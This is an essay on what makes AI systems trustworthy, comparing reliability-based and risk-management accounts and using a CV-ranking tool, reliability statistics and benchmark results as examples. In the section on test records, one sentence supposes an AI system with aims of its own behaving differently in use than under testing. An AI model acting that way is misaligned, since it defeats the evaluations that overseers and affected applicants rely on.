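# Defining the trustworthiness of AI systems through reliability and risk management

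## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

"Trustworthy AI" is the usual name for artificial intelligence that deserves the trust of the people it affects. The term is used in law as well as philosophy. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the aim of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI, is to foster trustworthy AI. Two ideas recur in accounts of what makes a system trustworthy: that it works reliably, and that someone has worked out what harm it might do and reduced the risk of that harm to an acceptable level. Yet most philosophers who study trust between people think that deserving trust takes more than reliability. Whether the same is true of software depends partly on facts about software and partly on what "trust" and "trustworthy" mean.

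### A tool that ranks job applications

An employer that receives eight hundred CVs for a post might use an AI tool to rank them against the job description, and a recruiter might then read the top forty. The European Commission classes CV-sorting software for recruitment as a "high-risk" use of AI, which the EU's AI Act allows on the market only if it meets mandatory requirements. The Commission's service desk for the Act describes a similar system that ranks candidates for employment agencies, and notes that caseworkers with many applications to get through "may rely heavily on the system". According to the October 2026 version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the requirements will not apply to such tools until 2 December 2027.

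Four parties depend on the tool, each for something different. The applicant needs it to read her CV correctly and weigh it fairly. The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, needs good candidates to appear near the top of the list, and needs to be able to defend the list if a rejected candidate complains. The provider, which develops the tool and sells it under its own name, relies on it to perform as well on the employer's applications as it did in the provider's own tests. The regulator, a public authority that enforces the Act, does not rank applicants itself, but it works on the assumption that the tool behaves as the provider's documents describe.

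The applicant has the most to lose if a recruitment system is unfair, but the least information with which to judge it. Such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups or people with disabilities, according to *Recital 57* (2024), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act. The applicant will have trouble finding out whether this has happened to her. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to discover why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in a hiring decision.

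### Reliance

Reliance is the least disputed of the three notions. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on X to do something means acting on the supposition that X will do it. X can be a person, an artefact or a natural process. We rely on a ticket seller to process a ticket, on a microwave door to open and on the tide to peak at half past eight. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, similarly describes relying on other people as acting in a way that presupposes something about their character or likely behaviour. Pettit sees no marked difference between this and relying on a bridge or a clock.

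The two formulations differ on whether reliance requires belief. Pettit requires a degree of confidence clearly above 0.5 that the other will behave as the plan assumes. Goldberg requires no belief, and allows that people may rely on something without being aware of it. Suppose an applicant with an unusual career gives the tool a 40 per cent chance of making sense of her CV, but applies anyway because there is no other way to apply. She relies on the tool under Goldberg's definition but not under Pettit's. Goldberg's wider definition fits the example better, because many applicants will not know that their applications pass through software before reaching the recruiter, yet their prospects still depend on it.

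Reliance can also be forced, whereas trust involves a willingness to depend on the other party, as *The Problem of Trust* points out. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* observes that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. A job applicant, for example, has an excellent practical reason to rely on a hiring tool, because she wants the job. That reason is not evidence that the tool is any good, and it gives her no ground for trusting it.

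### Trust and Baier's test

Trust is an attitude that a person has towards a party they depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry says that it requires us to be open to being let down and able to rely on the other party to be both competent and willing. We usually trust someone to do a particular task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example that you might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after your daughter.

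Trust also seems to require leaving the other party some room. If A trusts B to drive straight home but then secretly follows B's car, the trust is gone, though A may still rely on B to some degree. According to the same encyclopedia, however, a parent can trust a teenager with the car and still buy extra insurance. There is no settled line between prudent planning and checking that displaces trust, and an employer deciding how many of the tool's rejections to reread faces this problem.

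The standard way of telling trust from reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. After someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food in a shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust it. Trust, Baier writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed had he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because they had only been relying on his habits. Similarly, the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* observes that it would be wrong to say a chair had betrayed anyone by collapsing.

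Later writers have tended to shorten the test to betrayal alone, which makes it too strict. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* restores the middle term between disappointment and betrayal, which is being let down. If a goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post and the defender fails to, the goalkeeper feels let down, but it would be absurd to say "betrayed". The same is true of an editor whose author misses a deadline, although the stronger word might fit if the author had sent the promised paper to a rival journal. The test should therefore distinguish disappointment from being let down, with betrayal as a special case of the latter.

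Suppose the ranking tool misreads a foreign diploma and puts a well-qualified nurse last. By Baier's test, her complaint against the tool looks like a complaint against a stopped clock. But she could properly say that the employer who installed it, or the company that sold it, had let her down. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes our trust in engineers as indirect in this way, because they "stand behind" the artefacts that we rely on directly. Some of what we call trust in AI may be trust in such people.

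The test concerns which reaction is appropriate, so the fact that somebody feels betrayed by a printer does not show that betrayal is an appropriate reaction to printers. The test also does not explain why one reaction is appropriate and the other is not. Philosophers look for the explanation in Katherine Hawley's idea that trust involves reliance "plus some extra factor". They disagree about what the factor is, and candidates include goodwill, a commitment and a duty. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, similarly divide the philosophical debate about AI into two parts, first how to establish that a system is reliable and then what the extra factor is.

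The formula leaves one term unspecified, and not everyone accepts even its general form. Thompson (2017), in *Trust without Reliance*, argues that reliance often accompanies trust but is not necessary for it. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) treats trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on the other party. This is somewhat plausible, since I can trust a friend with my house keys for twenty years without ever handing them over. It makes little practical difference for the ranking tool, because all four parties already depend on it. Ferrario departs from the formula in the other direction and treats trust as a measure of how efficient our reliance on a system is, so any reliance involves some trust.

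The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Faulkner with a more conciliatory proposal, that "trust" has two senses. Predictive trust means relying on a person or thing to do something and believing it will. If it doesn't, the right response is disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the trusted party *ought* to do it and will do it for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed. An employer can plainly have predictive trust in a ranking tool, but there is disagreement over whether "trust" should mean more than that.

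### Trustworthiness

A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A successful swindler's victims trust him although he does not deserve it, and an honest witness still deserves trust when the jury disbelieves her. Reliance can occur without either trust or trustworthiness. For example, you can rely on a friend who has never kept a secret to spread a piece of news, but that does not make the friend trustworthy.

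Like trust, trustworthiness normally has a scope. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, this is untrustworthy conduct in a babysitter, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. A ranking tool could fail in a similar way if the employer bought it to compare applicants' qualifications with a job description and it also marked them down for living far from the office. It might do so with perfect consistency, and even pick people who stay longer in the job, but nobody entrusted it with that judgement.

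How trustworthiness relates to reliability depends on how one fills Hawley's blank, that is, on what trust requires beyond reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trustworthiness as a kind of reliability but adds that it is not obvious what kind. If trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, a trustworthy person must be reliable *and* act from goodwill. If trust is reliance on someone to keep a commitment, the trustworthy person must have made one. If trust is just reliance with good prospects of success, being trustworthy means being reliable. Most philosophers find this last account too thin for people. For software, which on most accounts has no goodwill, it may be the only account on which the word "trustworthy" is useful.

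### Three separate questions

People arguing about trustworthy AI often conflate three questions: what it means for a system to be trustworthy, what evidence would justify trusting it, and whether people do in fact trust it. The European Commission writes that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", which could mean that AI systems in Europe will deserve trust, that Europeans will have good grounds for trusting them, or only that Europeans will feel able to trust them.

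The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust from justified trust. Trust is well-grounded when its object is trustworthy, and justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. Either can hold without the other. Suppose an employer checks an AI hiring tool against five years of past hiring, commissions an outside audit, finds nothing wrong and starts using the tool. A year later, the employer discovers that it marks down anyone with a gap in employment, which neither check had looked for. The employer's trust was justified but not well-grounded. If a competitor buys a trustworthy tool because he likes the salesman, his trust is well-grounded but not justified.

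Philosophers disagree about how closely trust should follow evidence. The principal thesis of *The Value of Trust* is that it normally should, so that we trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. This leaves room for exceptions, such as parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that the trust will make the teenager more responsible. Some philosophers go further and hold that trust can properly resist evidence, as when we stand by a friend under suspicion. Neither exception applies easily to the ranking tool. An employer's trust will not make the tool more reliable, and an employer who kept trusting it despite bad results would be failing the applicants.

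The third question is one for psychology and survey research. A poll in which most recruiters said they trusted the tool would answer it, but would provide almost no evidence about whether the tool deserved their trust. Public suspicion doesn't show that a system is bad, either. Ferrario, citing systematic reviews, reports that studies of people working with AI have not yet produced consistent and methodologically sound evidence about trust.

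### Two claims about AI systems

There are two competing claims about what makes an AI system trustworthy. The reliability view holds that trustworthiness consists in reliability, meaning the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A more modest version holds that reliability is all we should ask of an AI system. The second claim is that managing risk makes a system trustworthy. On this view, a tool that ranks job applications deserves trust once its provider and the employer have identified the harms it might do, reduced them, and judged what remains to be acceptable. This claim resembles what Karen Jones named "risk-assessment views" of trust between people, on which we trust others whenever we see little risk in relying on them. Those views are usually criticized for making no attempt to distinguish trust from reliance. The two claims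 about AI can also lead to different conclusions about the same tool. A tool that always does exactly what its specification requires may still carry a serious risk of discrimination if the specification is bad, while one that makes frequent mistakes may carry little risk if a recruiter rereads every application.

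## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the classical definition. The probability measures the ability that the reliability view equates with trustworthiness, but it means little without the period and the conditions. A pump that is 99 per cent reliable over a week is only about 59 per cent reliable over a year if its failure rate stays constant, and it may do much worse pumping seawater than fresh water.

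### The survival function

Let T be the time at which a system first fails. Its survival function, R(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that it is still working at time t. Suppose that the chance of a failure in the next short stretch of time dt, given that there has been none so far, is always λdt, however old the system is. Then R falls by λR dt in each such stretch, so dR/dt = −λR. Since the system works at the start, R(0) = 1, and the solution is

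R(t) = exp(−λt).

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its mean time to failure is 1/λ. If the server that runs the ranking tool crashes on average once in 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001 per hour. The probability that it runs for 100 hours without a crash is exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, and for 1,000 hours it is about 37 per cent. Because the rate is constant, a server that has run for a year is as likely to crash tomorrow as one that started this morning.

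For the ranking itself, counting applications makes more sense than counting hours, because the tool can misrank people only when it is in use. If each application has the same independent probability p of going wrong, the chance of handling n in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small.

A constant failure rate is usually a poor approximation for a system that has learned its behaviour from data, though it is often a fair one for a hardware component in the middle of its life, after the defective units have failed and before the rest wear out. A trained model does not wear out. Whether it fails depends mainly on its inputs, and the same input tends to produce the same failure again. Suppose the tool misranks 20 per cent of applicants with foreign diplomas and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. An accountancy firm with no foreign-trained applicants would see about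 one failure in a thousand applications, while a hospital where half the applicants have foreign diplomas would see about a hundred, so no single λ describes the tool. Failures will also cluster, for example when an agency submits forty overseas nurses in one afternoon, and the rate will drift as applicants and their CVs change.

The classical definition of reliability assumes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these yet exists for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance all the web pages and instructions it will encounter.

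Reliability is easier to define for the ranking tool in one respect, because it does one job with one kind of document. But its failures are harder to identify than a server crash. If the tool places a good nurse 45th and the recruiter reads only the top 40, it may have failed, or it may have made a defensible judgement among strong applicants. Until the provider and the employer write down whether such a result counts as a failure, they cannot calculate a meaningful reliability figure.

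### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and safety

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right on some set of cases. It is evidence of reliability, but only an average over those cases. If 2 per cent of the CVs in a provider's test came from applicants who trained abroad, a screening tool could be wrong about all of them and still be 98 per cent accurate. A hospital whose applicants mostly trained abroad would find that tool close to useless.

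Consistency means getting the same result each time from the same input. If a nurse's CV comes 31st on Monday and 58th on Tuesday against the same competitors, the tool is inconsistent. Because the recruiter reads only the first forty CVs, her chances depend on the day. But a consistent tool is not necessarily reliable, since one that wrongly put her last every time would be perfectly consistent. Under Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, a system that always fails also gets a perfect score. They run a task several times, take the observed success rate p̂ and compute (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and five failures score 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of research questions for AI agents, the least accurate of 15 agents answers 12.9 per cent of questions correctly and the most accurate 79.2 per cent, yet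 both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or surroundings are unusual. The tool would not be robust if it handled ordinary CVs well but read straight across the page of a two-column CV, mixing a job in intensive care with a list of hobbies. Whether that also makes the tool unreliable depends on the specified conditions. Two-column CVs are common, so any sensible specification would include them, and misreading them would make the tool unreliable. If an applicant sends a photograph of a handwritten letter and the provider never said the tool could read one, a bad result shows that its robustness is limited but doesn't contradict its stated reliability.

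Safety concerns the harm a system does, including the severity of its failures and not just their number. If a tool that screens job applications crashes every other Friday and the recruiter then reads them by hand, the tool is unreliable but does applicants little harm. A reliable tool can still harm many parents if its specification requires it to reject anyone with a career gap of more than a year and it does so flawlessly. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, to mean limiting the harm done when an agent breaks its operating rules. They compute the risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and they leave it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

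### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the provider tries the tool on 300 applications and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p and the tests were independent, the probability of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or about 1 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher rate 300 clean results would occur less than one time in twenty. A large employer could therefore see up to about 100 failures in 10,000 applications without reason to doubt the provider's results.

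After n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. To bring it down to one failure in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Showing that by testing alone would be impractical, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation standards therefore also impose requirements on how engineers develop flight software and qualify equipment for its environment.

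The bound is also easy to misread. If the 300 tests are really thirty CVs in ten layouts each, and the ten layouts of a CV always pass or fail together, the provider has in effect run thirty tests and the bound is 9.5 per cent. A bound for all applicants also doesn't necessarily hold for each group of them. If fifteen of the 300 CVs came from people with foreign diplomas, the clean record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent for that group. That figure should matter much more to an applicant with a foreign diploma than the bound for all applicants. The calculation also depends on the tool behaving in use as it did in the test, which a system with aims of its own may not do.

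### Right once and right every time

A system that is right 96 per cent of the time will be right on all ten of ten independent tries only about 66 per cent of the time, because 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. Suppose the ranking tool checks each CV against ten requirements, judges each requirement correctly 96 per cent of the time, and moves an applicant to the bottom if she seems to miss any of them. A fully qualified applicant would then have about a one-in-three chance of being moved to the bottom.

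Whether failures are independent matters here. A system that always fails on the same 4 per cent of cases will get the other 96 per cent right every time. Real systems fall somewhere between this pattern and fully independent failures, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured where. The researchers wrote 136 families of simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family has an original question and three close variants, for 544 questions in all. At least three of four people had solved each original without tools. The researchers put every question to each of 18 AI models six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would answer the same question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family.

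| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered a question correctly four times in a row 88 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 69 per cent if its errors had been independent, but many of them were on questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

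Models' results on variants of a question were quite different from their results on repeats of it. If Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of answering each of four variants correctly, and the results were independent, it would get all four right 77.4 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 80.5 per cent, so failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail a near copy of it. This makes a ranking tool harder to test, since it may read nine nurses' CVs correctly and misread a tenth that looks no harder.

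Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong attempts out of 108, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures combined. An employer who buys a second tool from another company to check the first may therefore get much less protection than they would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

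A recruiter also cannot predict a model's mistakes from what she finds difficult herself. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across question types. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

These percentages probably exaggerate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed at least once. A single person got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on one try, but people weren't tested on sixteen tries in a row. The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of attempts, and its family score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent if refusals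 and other non-answers counted as correct. Refusing to count mugs is plainly a failure for a general assistant, but if the ranking tool declined to score an unusual CV and passed it to a human, that might be the best outcome for the applicant.

Reliability also depends on operating conditions. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5 per cent at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work longer on each answer, but 63.1 per cent at low effort. A provider that lowered the setting to save money could make its product considerably less reliable without changing the model.

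### Measurements of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested longer tasks. They ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. (They left out another 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key.) Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Their overall reliability score averages three scores between 0 and 1, for consistency, robustness and predictability.

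The Princeton project's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On its public scoreboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability.

The comparison between those two ranges supports only limited conclusions. The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its normal accuracy, and most agents already score close to 1 on two of the three kinds of disturbance, so that part of the overall score has little room to rise. An agent that always fails can also get full marks for outcome consistency, which raises the scores of the weakest agents. On Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure, which requires answers to be right as well as consistent, some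 recent improvements have been large. Claude Fable rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2. But the questions in that test are short and simple, and newer agents still fail often at some kinds of work. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* report of November 2026 describes 53,100 runs of 12 models, in which even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten.

The results on predictability are more worrying for an employer. Rabanser and colleagues divide predictability into calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated system that reports 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time. A system discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had not improved on GAIA and had sometimes got worse. They measured discrimination by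 pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57.

A recruiter deciding which rejected CVs to reread needs a tool with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A tool that reported 90 per cent confidence in every ranking and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help her choose.

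GPT-5.5's reliability varied with the task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, its consistency was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, and its accuracy was 62.8 and 79.5 per cent respectively. The claim "GPT-5.5 is reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task. A provider that builds a ranking tool on a well-known model can't use the model's customer-service score to show that the tool is reliable.

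How reliable a system needs to be depends partly on whether anyone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The ranking tool's output is only partly checked. The recruiter reads the top forty applications and will notice if an unqualified candidate is among them, but nobody reads the other 760, so the tool's mistakes about those applicants are the least likely to be discovered.

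### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply to the version tested. If the provider retrains the ranking tool, the 300 failure-free tests no longer bound its failure rate, unless the provider can show that the change did not affect the results. Rerunning the tests would give a new bound, provided nobody had used those CVs to tune the new version.

An AI system can become less reliable after an update even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, the old and new versions of a hiring tool might each misrank 32 of 800 applicants, making both 96 per cent accurate, but the new version might misrank a different 32. A recruiter who has learned over the past year to reread career changers' CVs, because the old version undervalued them, would then be checking the wrong CVs.

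*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what Hatherley calls update opacity, in which expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Users learn from experience when to rely on a system, but after an update what they learned may no longer apply. Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant change. In other cases it is recorded in technical documents that a clinician has no time to read in an emergency. Besides retraining, a new threshold, data source or interface can change the outputs or how users should interpret them.

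*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the system's explanations. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree because they have noticed that the explanations for different patients have become much the same, and some no longer trust the system. They could not have used the accuracy figure to check whether they were right, because it did not measure what had changed.

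The AI Act requires a new assessment when one of these changes is a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that many smaller changes are allowed without one but can still alter how much users should rely on the output. They propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change only when it is large enough to matter for their work and don't get too many notices. For instance, the provider of the ranking tool might run both versions on the same past applications and warn recruiters if more than three of the top forty differ.

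Copies of a system can also diverge. Two employers that bought the same ranking tool may end up running different versions because of local data or different update schedules, so neither can simply rely on the other's test results. Test results can also become outdated without any updates to the tool. Applicants gain new qualifications and write CVs in new ways, so an unchanged tool may be working under conditions that its test didn't cover.

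## The case for defining trustworthiness as reliability

Suppose the provider of the ranking tool has tested it thoroughly, repeats the tests after every update, and can show that it rarely misranks applicants from any group. According to the reliability view, it would be a mistake to also ask whether the tool has goodwill or takes its duties seriously. The view has three versions, which disagree about what to do with the word "trust".

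On the identity version, an AI system's trustworthiness is the same thing as its reliability, so a sufficiently reliable ranking tool is trustworthy. On the replacement version, the concept of trust does not apply to AI, so no ranking tool is trustworthy, however well it works, and we should ask for reliable AI instead. On the derivative version, reliance is the basic relation between people and AI, and trust is a property that reliance has in varying degrees. An employer who relies on the tool therefore always trusts it to some extent.

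An employer could accept any of these versions and still ask the provider for much the same test results. But if a salesman calls a very reliable tool trustworthy, his claim is true under the identity version and a category mistake under the replacement version.

### Trustworthiness as nothing more than reliability

The argument for equating trustworthiness with reliability starts from the idea that a party deserves trust if it has the properties that make it wise to depend on. For a babysitter, these include her motives, which affect what she does when the parents are out. A tool that ranks CVs has no such motives, so we only need to assess how well it works.

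Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, comes closest to quantifying trustworthiness as reliability. The paper concerns trust between software agents, such as programs that buy and sell goods. Before dealing with a seller, a buying agent calculates the seller's past success rate at similar tasks and compares it with a threshold. Sellers above the threshold are trustworthy. The threshold must be high enough that relying on the seller is less risky for the buyer than doing the task itself. The score applies to only one kind of task, so an agent that is trustworthy at collecting purchase data may be untrustworthy at keeping it private.

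However, a success ratio records past performance, whereas reliability is an ability. Taddeo's ratio would rank a new seller with ten successes in ten attempts, who scores 1, above an established seller with 990 in 1,000, who scores 0.99. But at the 95 per cent confidence level, the new seller's true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, while the established seller's is unlikely to be above 1.7 per cent. Anyone who equates trustworthiness with reliability should therefore define it as the underlying ability and treat the record as evidence of that ability.

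Ferrario describes a related "contractual" approach, due to Jacovi and colleagues, on which an AI system deserves trust exactly when it does what it is supposed to do in the setting where people use it. If "supposed to" means whatever the provider wrote in the specification, then a hiring tool specified to reject every parent with a long career gap is trustworthy as long as it does so without error, which few applicants would accept. Defining trustworthiness as reliability avoids this result if "supposed to" covers everything a decent hiring process requires, including fairness, but then most of the argument about trustworthiness becomes an argument about what belongs in the specification.

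Durán and Pozzi give the harder case of a neural network that researchers reported could sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if we call the network reliable, a judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their nose would violate their right to due process. Someone who defines trustworthiness as reliability can reasonably reply that the judge is at fault, not the network, but they then concede that a court needs to know more than a system's reliability before deciding whether to use it.

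### Ryan's argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

The best-known argument for replacement comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that people can trust can be trustworthy.
2. Trusting someone, as opposed to relying on them, involves expecting them to act from goodwill or because they ought to.
3. AI has no feelings, so it cannot act from goodwill.
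4. AI cannot bear responsibility for its actions, so it cannot act on an obligation.
5. Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and AI cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by listing five components of trust between people. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes them competent, is vulnerable to their actions, could be betrayed by them, and expects them to act from a certain kind of motive. AI can satisfy the first three, which are all that "rational" accounts of trust require. On those accounts, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what we want, which Ryan argues is merely reliance.

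The premise that something is trustworthy only if people can trust it is ambiguous. People can take a trusting attitude towards software, which the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls "quasi-trust". Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. So "can trust" has to mean "can appropriately trust", which makes the premise close to true by definition. The argument then depends on the account of trust in the second premise.

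Ryan defends that account with an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave, yet they would not call him trustworthy. If trust were just prediction, his good record should be enough. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust them. People who sign a peace treaty may have to trust an enemy with a terrible record. These points don't fit the ranking tool well. If two employers have the same test results and the same vacancies, and only one trusts the tool, at least one of them has probably misread the results. This supports Ryan's claim that we rely on such a tool rather than trust it.

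But we do not always look for goodwill in people either. Ferrario points out that trust in professional life can rest on competence and reliability, with little regard for anyone's feelings. A hospital can trust a temporary anaesthetist whom nobody there has met. Ryan could answer that the hospital still expects her to do what an anaesthetist ought to do, so the example counts against the view that trust requires goodwill, but not against the view that it requires obligation. Ferrario also objects that applying an account of trust between people to machines is a choice that needs its own justification. Ryan gives a partial justification, which is that we do not think a broken lift or computer has betrayed us.

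That appeal is weaker than it looks, because Ryan contrasts betrayal with disappointment and leaves out being let down. Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, which refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal. His feeling might still be appropriate even if the robot did not betray him. But Tavani also admits that the robot could not have acted otherwise, given its programming, and this seems to count against feeling let down as much as against feeling betrayed.

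The premise about feelings is strong for a tool that only sorts CVs. Ryan argues that an AI system may have goals but that nothing matters to it, so it cannot be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on it. Ryan restricts the argument to "narrow" AI, systems built for limited tasks. A provider can now build a ranking tool on a general-purpose model, which hardly counts as narrow. Still, having more abilities does not amount to having feelings, so a critic would have to show that such models care about something. Some philosophers avoid the issue by basing trust in AI on a minimal kind of agency or on the developers' obligations.

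The premise about responsibility is partly a claim about who should be held liable for mistakes. Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame developers for learning systems they do not fully control. Ryan replies that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer should not be able to excuse itself by saying that the car decided for itself. Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy will help companies evade responsibility. Whether it does is an empirical question, but a company that calls its bridge safe is still liable if the bridge collapses.

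If the argument succeeds, no AI system can be trustworthy, not even a perfectly reliable ranking tool, so the identity version is false. Ryan therefore proposes dropping the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replacing it with "reliable AI".

It also doesn't follow that reliability is all we should ask of AI. A ranking tool cannot care about applicants, but that doesn't settle whether it should treat them fairly or whether they should be able to get an explanation, since neither demand requires the tool to have motives. Ryan also wants the organisations that use AI to be trustworthy. On this view, users in an eBay auction rely on the algorithms but trust the company. Similarly, a nurse might trust a hospital to treat her application fairly while only relying on its ranking tool.

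Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a specific function that is absent from our dealings with AI, so using Google Maps every day without knowing how it works does not by itself amount to trusting it. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, argue that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with medical AI. *Intentional machines*, which defends trust in medical AI, usefully separates two claims that critics often conflate: that we cannot trust AI, and that we should not.

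### Whether communicating reliability is enough

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) defend both claims. They consider a party morally trustworthy if it does the right thing for the right reasons, and they think current AI cannot act for moral reasons. Unlike Ryan, they also argue that even if engineers could build a morally trustworthy AI, this would not help the people who have to decide when to follow its advice.

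One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare services use when someone reports that a child may be at risk. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score. If the score is above a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate, sometimes using information the tool lacks, such as the fact that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. The screener should follow the score when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. If she always did so, her reliance on the tool would be perfectly calibrated.

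If a human adviser of perfect moral character replaced the tool, the screener still would not know whether the adviser's estimate was right, because a person can have good character without knowing which facts predict the mistreatment of children. Giving the tool emotions would not help either. If it reported that a score of 15 out of 20 came from fear rather than sadness, the screener would still have to find out what it feared.

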